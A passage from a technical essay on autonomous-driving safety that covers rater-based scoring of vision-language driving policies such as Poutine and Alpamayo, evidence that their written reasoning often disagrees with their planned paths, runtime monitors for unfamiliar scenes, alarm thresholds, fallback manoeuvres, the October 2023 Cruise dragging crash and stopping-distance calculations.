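Δ_long and Δ_lat are the distances between the two paths along and across the direction of travel, and the τ values are the limits on those distances. At 11 metres per second or more, the limits are 4 metres along the road and 1 metre across it after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five seconds. The limits shrink at lower speeds, reaching half these values when the rated path starts from near standstill. A proposal within the limits gets the full score s, and the score falls quickly outside them. The program takes the best score among the three rated paths at each time, averages the two times and raises any result below 4 to 4.

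If the raters gave 10 to staying put for the robotaxi waiting at the paddle, a proposal that creeps forward 2 metres in three seconds and 3.5 metres in five also scores 10, because it is within the halved limits of 2 and 3.6 metres. It gets this score even though it may have taken the car past the worker. A path that hits the worker can get a 4, the same low score as a harmless path that the raters hadn't considered.

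Wagner and colleagues' multi-maneuver score, used with KITScenes LongTail, also allows for several acceptable paths. Each scene has three reference paths of different kinds:

| Kind of reference path | Score |
|---|---|
| Like the expert's | 10 |
| Right manoeuvre, wrong speed | 7 |
| Reasonable, but ignores the instruction | 4 |
| Leaves the road without a crash | 1 |
| Crash | 0 |

The program finds the reference closest to the path and, if it is one of the three better kinds, multiplies the reference's score by the path's similarity to it, which ranges from 0 to 1. A wrong-speed reference scores 7, so a path with a similarity of 0.75 to it gets 5.25. Jerky or winding paths lose up to two points. A path that resembles no reference gets 3.5 before such deductions, and one that contradicts the car's current motion gets 0.

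Both scores are open-loop, so they can't reveal compounding error. Suppose a policy always steers slightly left and drifts 20 centimetres a second. After five seconds its proposal ends one metre off, which is within the 1.8 metres allowed at normal speed, so it gets full marks. The next test starts again from the recorded position, whereas on the road the same policy would be two metres to the left after ten seconds. Other drivers don't respond to the policy either, so a proposal that cuts off an ambulance is penalised only if the raters foresaw it.

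Xu and colleagues chose open-loop scoring because realistic sensor simulation required too many resources. Wagner and colleagues compared their score with closed-loop results in a simulator and found a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. This is stronger than the correlation for distance error (−0.45, where −1 would be perfect), but it leaves about two thirds of the variation in closed-loop scores unexplained. Open-loop scores are much more useful for rejecting weak policies early than for approving good ones.

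### Poutine

Poutine won Waymo's 2025 challenge on WOD-E2E with a fairly small VLM of three billion parameters. Rowe and colleagues trained it in stages:

1. A much larger VLM wrote about 240,000 captions for recorded driving, listing the important objects and explaining the path. It received the car's actual future path, so that its explanation would fit what happened.
2. Poutine trained on 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan, learning to predict captions and paths.
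3. It did the same with 11 hours of rare scenes from WOD-E2E.
4. Reinforcement learning refined its paths on 479 images with human ratings, using the rater feedback score as the main reward.

In the last stage of training, Poutine generated eight paths for each image, and the training program made the paths that scored above the group's average more likely. Suppose six paths wait at a stop paddle and score 8, while two move off and score 4. The average is 7, so training favours waiting. If all eight move off and score 4, no path beats the average and the policy learns nothing from that scene. The method therefore helps only if the policy already gets some rare scenes right.

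On the validation set, the scores before reinforcement learning were:

| Training | Rater feedback score |
|---|---|
| General VLM, no added driving data | 5.59 |
| Japanese driving only | 7.74 |
| WOD-E2E only | 7.95 |
| Both, without captions | 7.94 |
| Both, with captions | 8.12 |
| Both, with captions, and writing out its reasoning before the path | 8.08 |
| The recorded path itself | 8.13 |

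The result from Japan is the most encouraging for unfamiliar streets, since traffic there keeps to the left and this version had never trained on Waymo's data. The score of 8.12 means that Poutine's five-second proposals were rated about the same as the path taken by the driver of the recorded car, not that Poutine drives as well as that driver.

On the test set, the final Poutine scored 7.99, compared with 7.91 before reinforcement learning. UniPlan, the next best design for which Xu and colleagues give details, scored 7.78. AutoVLA, another VLM-based policy, used distance error as its reward and scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues think the choice of reward explains why reinforcement learning helped Poutine more than AutoVLA, though the two also differed in their data and captions. These results are from 2025, and later entries may have beaten them.

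Poutine's reinforcement learning marked single proposals and never let the policy drive on from its own mistakes, so it doesn't solve compounding error.

The captions helped during training, but writing out the reasoning before each path did not. Huang and colleagues found the same in a more controlled test, where they trained versions of one policy on the same clips and changed only the reasoning labels. Training with all the labels raised the planning score from 65.0 to 73.1 out of 100, even though the policy wrote no reasoning while planning. A version that did write its reasoning scored 70.2, while the matching version that didn't scored 70.9. Writing the reasoning also increased the time per decision from 0.2 seconds to 1.7, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 23 metres.

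### Alpamayo

NVIDIA relied more heavily on written reasoning. *Alpamayo-R1* criticises earlier driving datasets for vague explanations ("be cautious") and for giving reasons the driver could not have had. A labeller who watches a whole clip may write that the car slowed for a child who had not yet appeared. A network trained on that label learns to mention a child who is not in its input. Poutine's captions carry some of this risk, because the captioning model received the future path.

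NVIDIA's labellers first watch the two seconds before a decision and note what could have influenced it. They then watch the next six seconds and choose what the car did from a fixed list, with at most one decision about speed and one about steering. In their written explanation, they may cite only evidence from the first two seconds. People label about a tenth of the data, and a general AI model labels the rest by a similar procedure. At the lane closure, the labeller would have to choose between "yield", for the ambulance, and "stop", for the paddle, and could record the conflict between them only in the explanation.

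Training has three stages. The VLM first learns to produce paths, then learns to write explanations and paths together, and finally goes through reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning reward combines another AI model's rating of the reasoning, the agreement between reasoning and action, and the quality of the path.

NVIDIA reports up to 12% better planning accuracy on difficult cases than a version that produced only paths. In closed-loop simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. The closed-loop results are more valuable because they include the effects of the policy's own errors. But NVIDIA ran these tests itself, and the percentage reductions don't show how often the car still left the road. NVIDIA also drove the system on city streets, where it took 99 milliseconds per decision.

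Outside tests of later versions gave mixed results. Wagner and colleagues tested ten reasoning models, and Alpamayo 2 scored highest with 5.06 out of 10, followed by Alpamayo 1.5 with 4.69. Alpamayo 2's median was only 3.5, the score for a path that matches no reference, so many of its paths probably matched none. On nuReasoning, however, Huang and colleagues gave Alpamayo 1.5 a score of 50.5 out of 100, below the 55.7 of a conventional end-to-end model. Of the two, only the conventional model had trained on nuReasoning, which suggests that general knowledge doesn't replace examples from the target streets.

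### When the path ignores the reasoning

A VLM's reasoning can only help in a new situation if the path it plans follows that reasoning. Wagner and colleagues checked whether it does in 400 test scenes. Each model first wrote down four actions, one for steering and one for speed in the next three seconds and again in the two seconds after that, and then gave a path. A small language model assigned each written action to a category, such as braking or steering left. A program then used simple rules to derive the actual actions from the path and compared them with the written ones.

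The last column shows the score when a simple vehicle model carried out the written actions in place of the model's own path.

| Model | All four actions agree | Average agreement | Score of own path | Score of written actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 56% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 61% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| OneVL | 39% | 77% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| AutoVLA | 29% | 59% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
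| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 67% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 77% | 4.40 | 4.55 |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 50% | 2.15 | 3.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 73% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 71% | 4.18 | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 61% | 3.57 | 3.89 |

The first column looks worse than the second partly because it requires four matches at once. If each action matched independently 77% of the time, all four would match in only 35% of scenes. Even so, an average agreement of 56% for the best planner in the table is poor.

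For eight of the ten models, the written actions scored better than the path. Wagner and colleagues describe these models as good planners with bad decoders. The two Alpamayo models scored worse when the vehicle model followed their written actions. Some of that loss may come from the conversion, because commands like "steer slightly left" are coarse. Even the expert's actions scored only 5.93 when reduced to such commands.

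The researchers then removed the reasoning from four models, and three improved slightly while one got slightly worse. They also made the Alpamayo models' reasoning increasingly random until it was nonsense, but the paths stayed mostly sensible. The part of the model that produces the path probably takes most of its information directly from the images.

The program classified reworded driving actions correctly in about 95% of cases across English, Spanish and Chinese, and accepting its second-best reading as well raised the agreement only moderately, so misreadings probably don't explain the low figures. A more serious limitation is that all of the tests were open-loop, and Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that closed-loop tests remain to be done. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning improved agreement between reasoning and action by 37%. This is compatible with the low figures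 here, because NVIDIA tested an earlier version with its own measure, and a relative gain can start from a low level.

I think VLMs could still be useful for driving despite this finding, because training on reasoning labels improves results on these benchmarks whether or not the car's actions match its text. But the finding undermines the claim that a car can handle a new scene because it can describe the right response. It also limits what an investigator can learn from a log. If the log reads "wait for the worker" and the car moves off, the text may describe a better plan, but it doesn't explain what the car did.

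Developers could use the lane closure to test whether the model's reasoning guides the car. They would first change "the worker shows STOP" to "the worker shows SLOW" in the model's text, leave the images unchanged, and check whether the path changes from waiting to moving. Then they would change the paddle in the images and check whether the text and the path both change to match. The second test matters because a car that follows its text regardless of what the cameras show would be dangerous whenever the text is wrong. The developers should repeat both tests in closed loop, on combinations they kept out of training, and report how often the car drove safely and how often its text matched its movements.

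## Detecting an unfamiliar scene while driving

No training set includes every combination of events, so a car also needs a way to detect when its policy may be unreliable. A runtime monitor is a separate check that runs while the car drives and raises an alarm when the scene or the policy's output looks wrong. It addresses Koopman's complaint that robotaxis often don't detect when they are in trouble.

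### What a monitor can measure

The cheapest monitors reuse numbers that the driving software has already computed. When a network processes an image, one of its last layers produces a list of numbers, called features, that summarises the image. A monitor can measure how far these features are from those of the training images. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) does this with the Mahalanobis distance D:

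D²(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

Here φ(x) is the list of features for image x, and μ_c is the average list for training images of class c, such as trucks. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. The formula gives the distance from the image to the nearest class, and a large distance means the image is unfamiliar. *MahaVar* (2026), one later refinement, also uses how much the distances to the different classes vary.

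Suppose one feature measures how wet the road is and another measures how bright its reflections are, with a correlation of 0.9 in training. A scene 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 1.5. A scene 1.5 standard deviations above average on wetness and 1.5 below on reflections has a distance of 6.7, although neither value is unusual by itself. The distance can therefore detect an unusual combination of values if the two features were strongly correlated in training.

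Engineers can also train several driving networks and measure how much they disagree. One monitor in *MarMot* (2023) uses ten networks of the same design, each trained with different starting weights and a different split of the data. Its score is the standard deviation of their outputs. *Mimir* (2025) notes that training several models makes this approach much more expensive to deploy. A cheaper version uses one planner to generate many candidate paths and measures how far they spread. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), a simple rule based on that spread raised a simulated driving score by 1.7%. But models that learned from the same recordings can all make the same mistake, and measuring disagreement won't reveal it. For example, ten networks that all learned to follow the car ahead will agree to follow it past a stop paddle.

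An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. If it trains only on ordinary driving, it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and others badly, so the difference between the original and rebuilt pixels can measure how unfamiliar a scene is. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested this method in a simulator with added darkness, rain and snow. Their monitor predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. The method may miss smaller changes, such as a road worker's paddle that shows STOP instead of SLOW, because they affect very few pixels, while darkness, rain and snow affect the whole image.

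Another kind of monitor predicts the next sensor readings and compares them with the actual ones. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports larger errors when objects in simple simulated scenes suddenly jumped to new positions. The size of the error depends on the area over which the monitor averages it, and *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) compares averages over the whole scene with errors in the affected region alone. If the paddle fills one of 200 image patches and the error there rises tenfold, the average over the whole image rises by only 4.5%. An ambulance that drives smoothly up to the queue also causes little error, because it moves as predicted. This kind of monitor is better suited to sensor faults. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) uses prediction errors to reject unreliable sensor data in simulated driving.

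Finally, a monitor can give a VLM the camera images and a written question, such as whether the scene is abnormal.

| Signal | Input | Computation | Delay | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from training features | Features of the current image | One distance per class | Almost none | A new situation made up of ordinary objects |
| Disagreement among models | The same sensor data for every model | Several driving networks | One decision, if they run in parallel | A mistake that all the models learned |
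| Reconstruction error | The current image or the last few | One extra network | One pass through that network | A small but important detail |
| Violated expectation | Recent images, then the next ones | A network that predicts images | At least the time it predicts ahead | Anything that moves as predicted |
| VLM's judgement | Images and a written question | One large network | From 0.08 to 47 seconds in the tests below | Objects it describes wrongly, or a conflict it overlooks |

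### When every part looks familiar

A monitor that scores objects one by one does not flag anything at the lane closure, because the ambulance and the paddle are each close to the average for their type in the training data, and rain is familiar too. But at the invented rates used earlier, all of them occur together on only one mile in 500,000.

Scoring the whole scene at once doesn't solve the problem, because a real network has hundreds of features. With 512 uncorrelated features that follow bell curves, the squared distance of a familiar scene from the average is about 512 and typically varies by about 32 either way. If the ambulance, the paddle and the rain each push one feature 1.5 standard deviations from its average, those three features add 6.75 to the total instead of the usual 3. That increase of 3.75 is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

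A network's features may not contain the information needed to detect an unfamiliar scene. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then measured how well the Mahalanobis distance separated pictures of dogs from pictures of those three classes. It scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because training hadn't required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. They also trained classifiers on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real monitor can't do, and on difficult datasets even these couldn't fully separate the two. They argue that larger models and ensembles don't remove the problem.

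A scene's low joint probability is a poor reason for an alarm. If a street has 20 unrelated details, each equally likely to be present or absent, every combination has a probability of about one in a million. An ambulance next to a bakery may be as rare as an ambulance next to a STOP paddle, but only the paddle affects what the car should do about the ambulance. A monitor therefore needs information about what the objects mean for a driver, which is why researchers turned to language models.

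### Language models as monitors

In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues used the term "semantic anomaly" for an unusual combination of familiar things that can mislead a robot, such as a stop sign pictured on a billboard or traffic lights carried on a truck. Twice a second, their monitor turned the camera image into a written list of objects, and a language model reasoned about whether anything on the list could confuse the car.

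In the CARLA simulator, this monitor detected 92% of 50 anomalies. A Mahalanobis monitor detected 48%, and SCOD, which estimates the object detector's uncertainty, detected 30%. The scoring was generous, counting a single alarm at any time while an anomaly was in view as a detection. The language model also raised false alarms on 22% of ordinary checks, or nearly 1,600 an hour at two checks a second. A monitor that raised alarms at random at that rate would also detect 92% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. But the Mahalanobis monitor had almost the same false-alarm rate and detected about half as many anomalies, so the scoring rule doesn't explain the whole result. Many of the false alarms came from wrong descriptions of the scene. When the researchers supplied the true list of objects, the monitor detected every anomaly and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%.

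Because a language model that reasons at length is slow, *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) splits the work between two checks. The fast check turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with the most similar scenes from past driving. On a small onboard computer, object detection and this step together took about 0.05 seconds. If even those scenes are not similar enough, a large language model decides whether the anomaly calls for action, while the robot keeps a safe way out available. GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average to reason through an answer.

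With a larger model for the fast check and accurate object lists, the monitor detected 95% of anomalies in CARLA with 5% false alarms. A version that worked directly from images detected 86% at the same false alarm rate. Both results relied on reference scenes from past driving along the same routes. When the reference scenes came only from other routes, false alarms rose to 57% because the monitor flagged the new streets themselves. An operator expanding to a new city could have the same problem at first.

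Later, in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) asked 32 vision-language models (VLMs) whether real driving photographs were anomalous. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 70% of the anomalies and GPT-5 detected 77%, but both took about 25 seconds or more per image. A smaller VLM with seven billion parameters detected only 48% before further training. After training on several thousand labelled photographs, it detected 91% and took 0.08 seconds per image. Its accuracy of 94% implies false alarms on about 3% of normal images.

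This is the best result of its kind here, but the model would probably do worse in a car on the road. The training and test photographs came from the same collection, and an AI model drafted the labels before people corrected them. About 61% of the reviewed photographs counted as anomalous, so the label must include many scenes that a robotaxi meets every day. The trained model did better when several aspects of a scene were odd, such as the road surface and the vehicles on it, whereas no single aspect of the lane closure is odd.

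Results are weaker on video. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) ran a VLM on five-second stretches of clips made for the British driving theory test in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*. It took about half a second per check and detected 77% of hazards, but it also raised an alarm on 47% of the ordinary stretches. A more heavily compressed version of the model detected only 11% of hazards, although the same compression had worked well on still images. On video, 38% of the system's alarms were correct, below the target of at least 80%. Runwal and colleagues say the system meets that target, but they base this on results from photographs of damaged roads.

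The researchers also tested a conventional detector, which separated damaged roads from sound ones almost perfectly. They attribute this to differences between the photographs, since the damaged and sound roads came from different collections taken with different cameras. A buyer should check for such differences whenever a monitor has a near-perfect score.

In all these tests, the monitor checks whether something in the scene is out of place. Nothing is out of place at the lane closure, where an ambulance and a road worker are both at work. The difficulty is choosing the right action. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed for this. A VLM processes a clip that stops before the outcome and selects whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor compares this choice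 with the car's estimated movement. If the VLM chose "wait" at the paddle and the robotaxi moved off, the monitor would raise an alarm.

On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor detected 77% of wrong actions and raised false alarms on 12% of correct ones. A VLM that simply judged the whole video detected 54%, with 7% false alarms. In a variant where people marked the moment of decision, the monitor detected 65 of 70 needless reactions to harmless things but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are usually more dangerous. The variant took a median of 47 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor, and it judged movements that had already happened. To prevent a mistake, the monitor would have to judge the planned path in about a second.

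| Monitor | Tested on | Detected | False alarms | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhafsi and colleagues | Simulated drives | 92% | 22% | Two checks a second |
| Sinha and colleagues, fast check | Simulated drives, correct object lists | 95% | 5% | 0.3 s |
| Brusnicki and colleagues, trained model | Real photographs | 91% | 3% | 0.08 s |
| Runwal and colleagues | Hazard test videos | 77% | 47% | 0.5 s |
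| Adejumo and colleagues | Generated clips | 77% | 12% | 47 s |

The rows are not a ranking, because the tests differ in difficulty and in what counts as an anomaly.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

Most of these methods output a score, and engineers choose the value that triggers an alarm. Sinha and colleagues set this threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from normal driving. They mention conformal prediction as a way to get a guarantee about the false-alarm rate.

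Suppose engineers have scores from n = 999 familiar scenes and accept false alarms on a fraction α = 1% of familiar scenes. Conformal prediction sets the threshold at the score with rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈1,000 × 0.99⌉ = 990,

counting from the smallest. If a new scene comes from the same distribution as the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Only the top ten places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

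The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 999 scenes the engineers might have drawn. For any one set, the true rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. The scenes also need to come from separate drives, since 999 consecutive images at ten a second show less than two minutes of one trip. The guarantee covers all conditions together, so if it rains on one mile in 20, a monitor could raise false alarms on 20% of checks in the rain and none in dry weather, and still meet the target. Engineers can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for rain, but they then need enough scores from rainy drives.

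The calculation uses no unfamiliar scenes, so it doesn't limit how many of them the monitor will miss. If ambulances at lane closures produce the same scores as ordinary traffic, the monitor will miss 99% of them even though the guarantee still holds.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is too high for a moving car. At ten checks a second, a car makes 36,000 checks an hour and would raise 360 false alarms. A fleet of 4,000 cars would raise 1.44 million an hour, far too many for remote staff to review.

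Runwal and colleagues recommend responding only after several alarms in a row. The table shows the effect at ten checks a second. Because consecutive images look alike, the third column is calculated on the assumption that a false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another at the next check. Each unbroken run of false alarms counts as a single alarm in that column.

| Alarms required in a row | False alarms an hour, if checks are independent | False alarms an hour, if they persist | Average time to detect a scene flagged on half of checks |
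|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 36 | 0.2 s (3 m at 30 mph) |
| 2 | 3.6 | 32 | 0.6 s (8 m) |
| 3 | 0.036 | 29 | 1.4 s (19 m) |

If checks are independent, requiring three alarms in a row reduces false alarms from 360 an hour to one every 28 hours. But if false alarms tend to persist from one check to the next, the same rule removes only about a fifth of the runs of false alarms. Real checks are probably closer to the second case, since a strange billboard that triggers one alarm will still be in view at the next check a tenth of a second later. Engineers have to measure how much false alarms persist on real drives.

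Requiring three alarms in a row helps a slow monitor less. At two checks a second, the third alarm comes at least a second after the first, and a car at 30 mph travels 13 metres in a second. With the 47% false-alarm rate on video, a run of three false alarms would still start at about one check in ten, even if the checks were independent. Under the same assumption, the chance of three correct alarms in a row would fall to 46%.

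### Unfamiliar scenes and dangerous ones

A car can drive past a strange billboard without reacting. Sinha and colleagues tested a similar case with a drone that had to land on a red box. Its fast check flagged a keyboard on the ground nearby, and a language model correctly decided that the drone could land anyway. In a written test about an air taxi, GPT-4 called for action on 89% of the anomalies that needed it and on 10% of those that didn't.

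A dangerous scene can also look familiar. In the crash on 8 May 2026, traffic hid the police officer who had stopped the Waymo, and the intersection looked clear. Clear intersections are very common in driving data, so a monitor that checks only the current image for unfamiliar content probably would not have raised an alarm.

A monitor that looks for strange combinations can miss most ordinary perception errors. Elhafsi and colleagues tested whether their monitors could detect the object detector's mistakes in normal scenes. SCOD detected 80% of the errors but raised false alarms on nearly half the correct cases. The language model had a similar false-alarm rate and detected only 9% of the errors. A car may therefore need both kinds of monitor, although using both would produce more false alarms.

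Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that developers should judge a monitor by how well it catches the model's errors. They found that very good results at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety, and that the monitor that best detects such inputs may not be the best at catching errors.

One approach is to train the monitor on failures. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a small network that uses a driving policy's internal data about the road and nearby vehicles to estimate whether the policy will fail in the next two seconds. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.833 at separating moments before a failure from safe ones, while a monitor that checked whether successive planned paths agreed scored 0.715. But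 both caught only about half of the failures, and the new monitor's warnings came about 0.7 seconds ahead. Braking hard for 0.7 seconds on a dry road slows a car by about 12 mph, which isn't enough to stop a car traveling at 30 mph.

This method's main drawback is that it needs examples of failures. If the training failures are mostly collisions and departures from the road, the monitor may not react when the car blocks an ambulance. A monitor that learns only from normal driving isn't limited to known failures, but it also flags harmless novelties. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) offers a compromise. Its monitor needs only a few successful runs. Part of the monitor looks for unusual values in the policy's own features, on the reasoning that these are more closely related to failure than an unusual camera image. The monitor adds up its scores over a short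 period before raising an alarm.

Some failures also take longer to detect than others. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) distinguishes erratic behaviour, which a monitor should catch as quickly as possible, from steady behaviour that makes no progress, which takes longer to recognise. A robotaxi is behaving erratically if its planned path swings between the cones and the shared lane. A robotaxi still waiting for an officer who left ten minutes ago is making no progress, which a monitor couldn't detect from a single image.

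*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking whether a policy's planned path matches the reasoning it writes out. This could catch a car that writes "wait for the worker" and then moves off. But the best planner in Wagner and colleagues' tests rarely followed all of its written actions, so a strict check would raise an alarm in most scenes.

### Limits on detecting arbitrary unknowns

Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that in some settings no method can learn to reliably detect everything new, which developers sometimes hope a monitor will do. They add that some of the conditions behind these proofs may not hold in practice.

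Familiar and unfamiliar situations can produce the same sensor data. In heavy rain at 150 metres, a police officer with a flashlight and a pedestrian with a phone may look identical to the camera. If they do, no calculation on that image can tell them apart, so the car has to get closer or use another sensor. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they never overlap with familiar ones.

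A monitor built from a finite set of recordings can't detect every unfamiliar scene, roughly because the recordings don't show exactly where ordinary driving ends. The monitor has to accept ordinary streets that weren't in the recordings, or it would raise an alarm on every new block. It will therefore also accept some scenes that are truly unfamiliar. Someone who knew how the monitor worked could choose only scenes that it would miss.

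These results don't rule out detecting particular kinds of unfamiliar scene. A developer can name the kinds that matter, such as ambulances at lane closures, and test the monitor on examples not used to build it. If it flags all of 20 examples, the developer can be 95% confident that it would detect at least 86% of similar scenes. The test doesn't measure its detection rate for flooded roads or parade floats, which need their own tests.

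## Choosing a safe fallback

When a monitor raises an alarm, the car needs a response that is safer than carrying on. The options range from easing off the accelerator to reversing out of the street, and each depends on some part of the car still working. Engineers have to decide in advance when the car should use each one, because an unreliable policy can't be trusted to choose.

| Response | Trigger | What must still work | When it makes matters worse |
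|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Shorter view, or a first alarm | Brakes, distance measurement | Fast traffic or an ambulance close behind |
| Widen margins | An object the car can't identify, or a very uncertain forecast | Object positions, free space on the other side | The extra room comes from the oncoming lane or a work area |
| Switch to a simpler planner | Erratic or rule-breaking paths from the learned policy | Perception, which must not share the policy's fault | The scene needs a manoeuvre the simpler planner lacks |
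| Reroute | A blocked or flooded road with a turning before it | Map, position, normal driving | The detour has the same problem, or the whole fleet takes it |
| Pull over | A fault that leaves the car steerable, or the edge of its ODD | Steering, side sensors, a free space | Someone is under or beside the car, or the space is a bike lane or fire-station exit |
| Stop in lane | Loss of steering or of reliable perception | Brakes | On a freeway or a railway crossing, or in an ambulance's way |
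| Back out | A dead end with nobody behind | Rear sensors, reverse steering | A queue, or people on foot behind the car |

A car must choose a fallback that its working parts can still carry out, so it can't try the options on this list in order. For example, a car whose cameras have failed should not try to find a parking space. Rerouting needs almost the whole system working, while stopping in lane needs little more than brakes.

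Slowing down is usually the best first response because it leaves most other responses available. Rerouting needs a different kind of check, because a detour could be free of obstacles for its first 50 metres and still lead into a fire scene. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most runtime filters check for collisions and departures from the drivable area, and proposes also testing whether a command still lets the vehicle complete its trip and avoid restricted areas.

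### Minimal risk condition

SAE International, which sets the industry's standard vocabulary, defines a minimal risk condition in J3016 as a stable, stopped condition to which a person or the automated driving system brings a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A driverless car has to reach this condition without a person's help. Depending on the fault, it may stop in its path or move out of traffic first.

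The definition requires a reduction in risk, but the result may still be dangerous. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, describe the minimal risk condition as the state with the least risk in the current situation, and in a motorway lane even that state can be a bad one. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a stop made without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even though it may end safely, as any other manoeuvre might.

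Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car perhaps shouldn't drive on a stretch of road where the best available stop is still too dangerous, even if it can handle the road in normal conditions. A developer could apply this by checking each route for places to stop before adding it to the ODD. Their paper concerns privately owned cars, and they note that a fleet has the further problem of several cars needing the same shoulder.

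Two safety standards apply to the choice of fallback. ISO 26262 deals with hardware and software faults, and its companion, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the function isn't good enough for the situation. NHTSA called this "functional insufficiency" in its letter about emergency scenes. Under ISO 21448, developers have to identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, reduce the risk by changing the function or restricting its use, and provide evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from scenarios they haven't thought of. For the lane closure, they would have to treat spray on the lens together with a siren as a possible trigger and show what the car does then.

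UL 4600, a standard that the safety organisation UL published in April 2020, requires a safety case, a structured argument that states safety goals and explains, with evidence, why the system meets them. The standard doesn't prescribe a fallback manoeuvre. If a developer claims that its car always reaches an acceptable stop after losing a camera, an assessor can ask whether that holds in a tunnel without a shoulder.

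### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company. According to Cruise's report to NHTSA, the robotaxi steered right and braked hard but still struck her. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull out of traffic, dragging her forward. She survived with severe injuries.

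Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) attributes the dragging to a manoeuvre meant to improve safety. The car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition and had not detected the pedestrian underneath it. His *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that the software lost track of her after the first impact and failed to detect her during the dragging, even though her legs were partly visible to one of the car's cameras.

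Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October and recalled 950 units of its software on 7 November. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on the case describes the defect as the car trying to pull over when it should have stayed stopped. The report's field for the cause is also blank.

Pulling over after a collision is often sensible. A car that has lost a mirror to a passing van is safer at the kerb than in a traffic lane, where the next vehicle may hit it. But the manoeuvre is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its way, and Cruise's software inferred that nobody was because it had misclassified the impact. The perception system had just lost track of a person, so its failure to detect anyone afterwards was poor evidence that the road was clear.

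Koopman proposes that after a crash with a pedestrian, the car should wait for remote confirmation before moving. That rule would not have helped unless the car had detected that it hit a pedestrian. A stricter rule would keep the car still after any contact whose cause it can't identify, with exceptions for fire or a railway crossing. This would leave some cars standing in traffic after trivial bumps, which is a real problem on a fast road but a small one on most city streets.

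### Matching speed to the view ahead

A car can only use "stop" as a fallback if it has room to stop. The earlier stopping-distance formula, with the deceleration a in place of tyre grip, is

d = vt + v²/2a,

where v is the speed and t the delay before the brakes act. Solving for speed gives

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad).

Take a delay of 0.5 seconds, wet braking at 4 metres per second squared and a view of 20 metres. The limit is

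−2 + √(4 + 160) = 10.8 metres per second,

or about 24 mph. Above that speed, the car can't stop for a stationary object that comes into view 20 metres ahead.

| View ahead | Dry road, 7 m/s², 0.5 s delay | Wet road, 4 m/s², 0.5 s delay | Wet road, 4 m/s², 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 8.8 m/s (20 mph) | 7.2 m/s (16 mph) | 4.8 m/s (11 mph) |
| 20 m | 13.6 m/s (30 mph) | 10.8 m/s (24 mph) | 8.0 m/s (18 mph) |
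| 40 m | 20.4 m/s (46 mph) | 16.0 m/s (36 mph) | 12.9 m/s (29 mph) |

The last column accounts for the extra delay when a monitor needs several alarms in a row or a language model runs a slow check. With a 20-metre view, one extra second reduces the safe speed about as much as a wet road does compared with a dry one.

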